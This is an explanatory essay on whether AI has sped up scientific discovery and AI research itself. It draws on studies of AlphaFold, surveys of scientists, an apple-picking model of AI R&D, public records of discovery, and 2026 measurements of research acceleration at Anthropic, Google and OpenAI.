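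The effect on later research was much smaller than the fall in cost. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Some of that could be work that researchers would otherwise have done on better-known proteins, so the total amount of research may have risen by less. They found no evidence so far of more early-stage drug development aimed at the proteins whose structures were newly predicted. Five years is a short time in drug development, and companies also need to know things that a protein's shape doesn't show, such as whether blocking the protein would help a patient.

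AlphaFold didn't make structural experiments obsolete either. Hill and Stein found that biologists determined structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, and seemed to use the predictions in this work. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared more than 530,000 proteins whose AlphaFold predictions varied in quality, and found a larger effect. Where usable predictions covered the whole protein, scientists submitted 41% more experimental structures to the public database. Both results could be true if scientists moved experiments from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, although Mohnen and Gans think that experimental activity also increased.

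Economists also disagree about whether AlphaFold encouraged exploration. Mohnen and Gans found that it directed experiments towards proteins close to existing knowledge, and that follow-up structures rose 64% for proteins scientists had already studied. But *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release. The answer may depend on what counts as novel. It also matters whether a study compares individual proteins or follows the whole field over time.

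### The range of topics scientists study

The same disagreement appears in studies of AI across science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers. It found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but as a group they covered a narrower range of topics and concentrated on areas with plenty of data.

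*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a similar narrowing of ideas across 39 million papers after the release of ChatGPT. It also finds that papers became less likely to report finding no effect. If that continues, more researchers may waste time on ideas that others have already tried without success.

However, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more highly cited, especially when researchers adapted AI to the problems of their own field. This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings about narrowing. Suppose 100 researchers used to study 50 topics, and AI leads them all to move to the 20 with the best data. Each might then write a more original paper than before, even though the group covers fewer topics.

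These studies compare researchers who chose to use AI with those who did not, so they can't show how much of the difference AI caused. Ambitious scientists may take up new tools sooner, and fields with plenty of data attract both AI and researchers. Older forms of AI also required more specialist knowledge. *This Time Is Different* (2026) analysed 4.8 million papers and found that generative AI had spread faster and more evenly across fields than earlier kinds, and that teams using it were smaller. The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found may therefore weaken as AI becomes useful in fields with less data. The smaller teams are an early sign that AI could ease the burden of knowledge.

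If automated researchers in an AI laboratory narrowed their range in the same way, they would duplicate more of each other's work, which would lower λ.

### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Scientists' own accounts suggest AI has moved the bottleneck in research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. They said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average, about a sixth of a 40-hour week, and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

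Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time AI saved them checking its work, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

A backlog can grow without research slowing. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a year and used to think of 12. If AI helps it think of 30, the backlog grows by 20 a year instead of two, but the laboratory still runs 10 tests. It will make more discoveries if it can pick the most promising 10 of the 30. If it can't tell which are promising, the extra hypotheses help little, just as extra drug candidates help little when a company has a poor test for them.

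The figures also rely on scientists' impressions of their own work. Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The 25% who reported a smaller backlog suggest that AI can speed up testing too, for instance when the test is an analysis of existing data.

### Partial and full automation

In all these cases people still chose the questions and judged the results. Academic scientists largely still did so in late 2026. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Scientists often asked ChatGPT to suggest broad directions, but typically supplied the specific research question themselves.

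The cases are therefore good evidence about partial automation. They fit Benjamin Jones's model, in which the tasks that aren't automated limit the benefit of automating the others. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI systems also decided what to study, which experiments to run and when to give up on an idea.

Those decisions could matter a great deal in drug discovery. Scannell and Bosley suspect that experienced scientists often have a good sense of which tests are valid, but give too much weight to cost, speed and fashion. Managers can easily count the compounds a laboratory has tested, but they can at best make an educated guess about whether a new test is valid. An AI system with better judgement might choose fewer and better tests. Scannell doubts that AI will help much in the near term, because the diseases with the worst tests also have the worst data for training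 it.

Better judgement would not remove the need for physical work. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task a computer can do. Under that assumption, the limits on research include choosing what to pursue, obtaining physical evidence and checking results. It would still take months or years to see whether patients in a drug trial had improved, and robots can so far automate only some kinds of experiment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that most of these are in chemistry, and that experiments involving animals are much harder to automate.

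Mathematics is an exception because researchers can do all the work, including the final check, on computers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says that automatic verification with proof-checking languages such as Lean removed a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science. Hall reports that by September 2026 AI had solved open problems in mathematics, but drug discovery and experimental biology had not sped up comparably. The same general AI systems were available in all these fields, which suggests that the difference came largely from how quickly and cheaply researchers could check results.

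AI research falls between the two. Its experiments run on computers, so they need no patients, laboratory animals or growing seasons, and AI systems can start them and read the results without human help. But no proof checker can confirm that a new training method will work in a large model, so researchers have to train models and measure the results, which takes computing power and time.

AI researchers also rely on imperfect tests. They try ideas in small training runs before using them in full-size models, much as drug companies test drugs in animals before giving them to patients. Some ideas that work in small runs fail in large ones, so testing thousands more ideas at small scale may add little. An AI laboratory can find out within months whether a result carried over to a larger model, and can use what it learns to design better small tests, while a drug company may wait years for the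 same information. But if AI researchers quickly use up the ideas that can be tested reliably in small runs, the remaining ideas will need larger and more expensive experiments, much as drug companies were left with the diseases that had the worst tests.

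## Whether AI research has sped up since AI joined it

In 2026, people using AI found software security flaws much faster than before and settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but up to August, public records of progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration. Evidence from inside AI companies is also mixed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google found no significant acceleration in its research overall. Even a real burst of progress may not lead to a lasting speedup, because each new model might quickly find every improvement within its reach and then stall.

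### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) treats the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. AI agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, however long they work. People pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree.

The share of improvements still to be found is:

improvements left = h × e^(−p×x − q×y) + (1 − h) × e^(−p×x)

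Here h is the share of improvements that agents can reach, x is spending on people and y is spending on agents. The rates p and q measure how quickly each kind of spending yields improvements. The first term covers the improvements that both people and agents can reach, and the second covers those that only people can.

Take an algorithm with 100 possible improvements, 40 of them within the agents' reach. Each $1,000 spent on people finds about 2% of all the improvements left, and each $1,000 spent on agents finds about 39% of those left within their reach:

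| Spending | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 4 | 25 |
| $5,000 | 10 | 37 |
| $10,000 | 18 | 40 |
| $25,500 | 40 | 40 |
| $100,000 | 86 | 40 |

The agents are far ahead at first, but people overtake them at about $25,500 of spending. A second $10,000 spent on the same agents buys almost nothing, so running two copies of an agent that matches one person does not match two people. The cheapest plan here is to spend about $5,500 on agents, enough for them to find 37 or 38 of their 40 improvements, and the rest on people.

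Once people take over again, each dollar they spend buys the same fraction of the remaining improvements as it did before the agents started. The agents have improved the algorithm without changing the rate at which people improve it, so in this model a single generation of agents has a level effect.

### One jump for each new model

A stronger model can find improvements that earlier models could not. Agents using it find these quickly too, and then progress returns to the pace of human research until the next release. Whether research speeds up overall depends on the size and timing of these jumps in progress.

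In the following example, people alone make an algorithm 20% more efficient every six months, or 44% a year. A new model also arrives every six months, and its agents add a jump:

| Jumps from four successive models | Growth in first year | Growth in second year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 44% |
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 107% | 107% |
| 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% | 90% | 263% |
| 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% | 142% | 66% |

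Equal jumps raise the growth rate once, when agents first join the research, and it then stays at the higher level. Growth accelerates if the jumps get bigger or more frequent. With four jumps of 20% in the second year instead of two, growth that year would be 199%. If the jumps shrink, growth falls back towards the human rate. The series with shrinking jumps has the fastest first year of all, so one year of very fast growth is poor evidence of what will follow.

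Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to be hard to see in practice, because companies release models often and keep improving the software around them. People also use AI in their own research, and their discoveries can give agents new easy improvements to make, such as adjusting the settings of a new method.

Agents could sustain the acceleration without people if each generation improved the next by more than the previous generation had improved it. Whether that happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond what the agents can currently find, which can vary between areas of research. Progress could speed up for several generations and then slow when the agents reach an area with few such improvements.

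The condition has the same role as the 15% threshold in the later calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, but the two models describe technology differently. The idea production function uses a single level, A, while the apple-picking model also includes which improvements are left, so two equally efficient algorithms can leave agents with very different opportunities for further improvement.

### How far agents reached

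Much of Cunningham and Shetty's evidence concerns agents that made real but shallow improvements. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, made one part of the software for training Gemini 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together gave an improvement of around 11%. Most were adjustments to settings, including changing the random seed, where any gain is more likely to be luck than a discovery.

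The public contest to train NanoGPT quickly allows a comparison between contributions from AI systems and from people. Over 77 records, programmers cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two of the contributions from AI systems gave speedups of about 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon, a training method that people invented during the contest, gave a speedup of 21%, and developers have since used it in very large models.

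Cunningham and Shetty say at one point that a typical jump is worth about a week of professional work, and at another that it is worth about a month. METR later introduced a more exact measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and agents would achieve the same improvement. In the example of the 100 improvements, it is $25,500. Agents do better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

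METR ran six long trials on the NanoGPT speed contest, starting from the March 2026 record, and found horizons from zero to about $3,000. METR estimates that each 1% speedup takes $2,500 of human labour, so the highest horizon corresponds to a speedup of only about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, though METR judged that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

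The horizons are tiny compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that METR estimated had gone into the contest, according to The Decoder. But METR did not test Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which came out before the end of July. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so agents that planned their experiments better could have done the same work for much less. METR doubts that better planning would have raised the highest speed the agents reached. METR also did not test people working with agents, which is how most AI research was done in 2026.

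### Public records of discovery

If AI has made research faster, the pace of discovery should have risen in fields where people use it. Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, looked for a change around January 2026 in public records of security flaws, mathematics and algorithms. They had AI agents collect and analyse the data, and warn that some mistakes probably remain.

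#### Security flaws

The clearest change was in security flaws. These are the numbers that four software projects and companies disclosed:

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

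Most of the extra flaws found in OpenSSL and cURL were credited to AI or to an AI security company. For Microsoft the share was 1.3%, though its staff may have used AI without recording it. In 2026, companies also spent far more on looking for flaws, so part of the increase came from more effort rather than better tools.

The flaws that AI found in cURL were more often minor than other cURL flaws. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more known software flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Attackers can exploit a flaw months or years after it is disclosed, so that gap may narrow.

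#### Mathematics

In mathematics, the number of papers rose quickly, but discoveries are harder to measure and need not have risen with it. New papers in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July on the main preprint site. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers on the same site did not contain more theorems, tables or figures than before, and that output per author had risen mostly because each paper had more authors.

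Cunningham and Rush therefore also checked lists of problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. From 2019 to 2025, just under two problems a year were solved from Ben Green's list of 100. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, mathematicians and AI systems settled two more and half of a third, and AI contributed to the half and to one of the other two. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, the recent pace was slower than before 2010, and none of the 17 solutions was due to AI.

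Solutions to the much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős jumped in 2026, and many of them were by AI. There was also an unexplained rise in 2024, and the dates are unreliable because Cunningham and Rush had to infer them from the years of the papers cited. They concluded that mathematics had probably accelerated somewhat.

#### Algorithms

Algorithms are the closest of the three to AI research, and here Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of seven series:

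| Record | Recent progress |
|---|---|
| Training NanoGPT | Steady since September 2025, with five small contributions from AI |
| Training an image classifier (CIFAR-10) | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
| Stockfish, a chess engine | About 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change |
| Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems | Yearly speedups of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
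| MIPLIB, a library of similar problems | Most improved solutions came in 2019 and 2020 |
| Compressing a fixed copy of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
| Multiplying large matrices, in theory | The best exponent fell from 2.3737 to 2.3713 after 2010 |

The result surprised Cunningham and Rush, since AI companies had announced many gains from using AI on their own software. Some of the series could hardly have shown an effect. The Gurobi figures stop in 2025, and compression and matrix records are so rare that a few months without one means little. NanoGPT and Stockfish are better tests, because people improve both regularly. But NanoGPT is also hard to interpret, since progress was slow for most of 2025 and then recovered, perhaps with AI help that nobody recorded.

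Secrecy may explain part of the difference between algorithms and the other fields. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret, whereas someone who finds a security flaw normally reports it. Anthropic also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 would help build frontier language models, so outsiders had weaker tools for this work than Anthropic's staff. The remaining explanations are that people spent less on AI for these problems, or that the problems are harder for AI than finding security flaws. In either case, AI laboratories might have sped up even though the public contests had not.

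### The results of autumn 2026

The mathematical record changed greatly after August. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a proof that two standard assumptions in computer science, the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, are false. Each hypothesis set a minimum time for solving a basic problem. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. The next day, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, according to a survey of young mathematicians by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff.

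The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI in November. Later that month OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. The first solution is an algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, and its number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the data have. The second disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about paths along the edges of many-sided shapes. On 2 December, as the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* describes, Anthropic posted a paper in which Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

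These results are strong evidence that mathematics accelerated. In 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale listed 18 problems for the next century. Cunningham and Rush counted five as resolved by August 2026, one of them with AI that year. The Riemann hypothesis and the linear programming problem, which are also on the list, bring the total to seven. AI contributed to three of the seven solutions, all in 2026. In April, Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems", but this was no longer a fair description by the end of the year.

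Few of these proofs make programs noticeably faster. The new method for 3SUM lowers the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992. For a billion numbers, this change alone would save less than 2% of the steps, and any extra work the method requires could easily cancel the saving. A large advance in theory can leave records for practical algorithms unchanged.

The number of papers rose as well. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two editions. In November 2026, it listed 1,665 for the 2027 edition. Its organisers say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They limited each author to five submissions and asked for a video of an author explaining the work. The doubling shows how much easier papers have become to produce, but the number of important results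 could have risen by much more or much less.

### Old problems and new ones

Mathematicians had accumulated open problems for centuries before AI could solve any of them. The burst of solutions in 2026 may be AI working through that backlog or the start of a lasting increase in the rate of discovery, and it could easily be both.

Imagine a field with 1,000 open problems, where people solve 60 each year and pose 60 new ones. A new AI system can solve half of the field's problems, old or new. In its first year it solves 500 old problems, and the yearly total jumps from 60 to 560. After that it can solve only the 30 or so new problems a year that are within its reach, so the total drops to about 90. AI has raised the lasting rate by half, but someone who looked only at the first year would think it had risen ninefold.

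Following one model over time would help show whether it is mostly clearing a stock of old problems or has raised the lasting rate of solutions. If it is mostly clearing a stock, solutions should become rarer within months, then more frequent when a stronger model arrives. If it has raised the lasting rate, solutions should continue at a similar pace between releases. Recording when each problem was posed would also help, because a stock of old problems can't explain quick solutions to questions first asked in 2026. The age of the problems solved so far is weak evidence, because famous open problems are nearly always old.

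AI moved from minor Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis within a year, which shows that successive models reached much harder problems. The jumps in difficulty from one model to the next grew, which produces acceleration, but this doesn't show how long the acceleration will last. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would have solved 99% of current questions by the end of 2026. Even if he were right, the pace after that would depend on how quickly people and AI systems could think of new questions worth answering.

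AI research also has a stock of old ideas, including published methods nobody has tested properly and code nobody has had time to speed up. Agents could work through these and cause a burst of progress that then fades. The stock would refill if better models made new methods practical, or if the agents had good ideas of their own. Mathematicians can check a proof without a training run, so the speed of mathematics in 2026 is probably closer to an upper limit for AI research than to a forecast.

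### Measurements at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Three sets of measurements from autumn 2026 come closer to the question, since they concern the companies that build the leading models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the only one by outsiders. Google assessed itself in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on that model, as did OpenAI in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). They measured different things:

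| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Growth of its models' benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the previous 19 months | About 1.9 times as fast |
| Google | Speed of AI research and development from start to finish | No significant acceleration |
| OpenAI | Share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided | 23% in March, 46% in October |

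#### Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment.

The estimate of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of earlier Claude models may have understated their ability, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, but that 1.3 times or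 3 times would not be surprising.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI's share of the rise would be 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the estimate of 1.4, the same share gives about 1.3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

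A single new method can also make benchmark scores rise faster for a while, even without any automation of research. Epoch AI found strong evidence that three of the four measures of AI capability it studied had accelerated, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's comparison period already included the first reasoning models, so their introduction is less likely to explain the later rise, but another new method could.

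METR's estimate is the judgement of well-placed outsiders, and readers can't reproduce it or check most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it described the evidence it had to leave out. It said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

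The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Separately, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

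METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, although agents had stalled quickly in METR's NanoGPT trials. Both results fit the apple-picking model. Each NanoGPT trial used one AI model on one small problem, whereas Anthropic kept replacing its models and could apply each one to many problems, so new improvements may have come within reach before the old ones ran out.

#### Google

Google concluded in October that its AI research and development process had not sped up significantly from start to finish. It also found that AI was automating some components of the process, while people remained involved.

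This need not conflict with METR's estimate. Google asked about the whole process, in which speeding up one step may save little time if slow steps follow it, and a modest speedup might not count as significant. At Google, for example, AlphaEvolve produced a 23% gain on one program but only a 1% gain on Gemini's training. Google's use of AI could also have been less advanced than Anthropic's. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat the figure for Anthropic as typical of the industry, particularly as the estimate for all developers was only 1.4.

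#### OpenAI

OpenAI's agents doubled their rate of unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October, but research did not necessarily become twice as fast. If all research consisted of such tasks, and agents instantly completed the ones they could do unaided while people did the rest, research would have been 1.3 times as fast as without agents in March and about 1.9 times as fast in October. That is a gain of a little over 40% in seven months. The real gain could be smaller, because people must check the agents' work and do things they would never hand to an agent.

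The average also combines very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. The success rate will understate agents' improvement if researchers give better agents harder tasks, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

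OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report in the series, describes how quickly the use of agents grew. Before June 2026, the research organisation's agents together ran for fewer hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, which rose to $2,400 by October.

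People still set the priorities. Planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so some of the increase would probably have happened without agents.

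Measures of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents more than doubled individual researchers' output. That would be a large gain, but far less than eightfold, and a laboratory's progress would rise even less if its compute for experiments did not keep up.

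### Why steady progress is ambiguous

Staff, computing power and AI help grew at the same time, so even a perfect measurement of the rate of progress wouldn't separate their effects. As with computer chips, a steady rate of progress may only mean that rising research effort has made up for falling research productivity.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year at a steady pace, and staff and compute together also triple research effort every year. How much AI has added to research effort is unknown. Each possible answer implies a different return to research effort (r), and a different future if staff and compute stop growing while AI help continues to rise as before:

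| Yearly growth in effort from AI help | Yearly growth in total effort | r | Eventual yearly growth in efficiency once staff and compute stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold | 1.0 | Falls towards zero |
| 1.5-fold | 4.5-fold | 0.73 | 34% |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 0.61 | 53% |

All three rows fit the same history. A sceptic could say that AI has contributed nothing, because progress is no faster than before. Someone else could reply that AI has contributed a great deal and that progress would have slowed without it. The second view is less encouraging for self-sustaining acceleration than it seems, because if AI helped a lot and progress still did not speed up, new ideas must have been getting harder to find at a faster rate.

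The average speed of research across several companies could rise even if no company sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose, and neither company had to grow faster for this to happen.

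A company could separate the effects by changing one input at a time. When it finishes a new AI model, it could give the model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, and make the others wait two months with the same staff and compute. The difference in what the teams discovered would measure the new model's contribution. The apple-picking model predicts that this gap would open mostly in the first weeks and then stop growing. If the new AI model had raised the rate of research, the gap would keep widening as long as the other teams waited.
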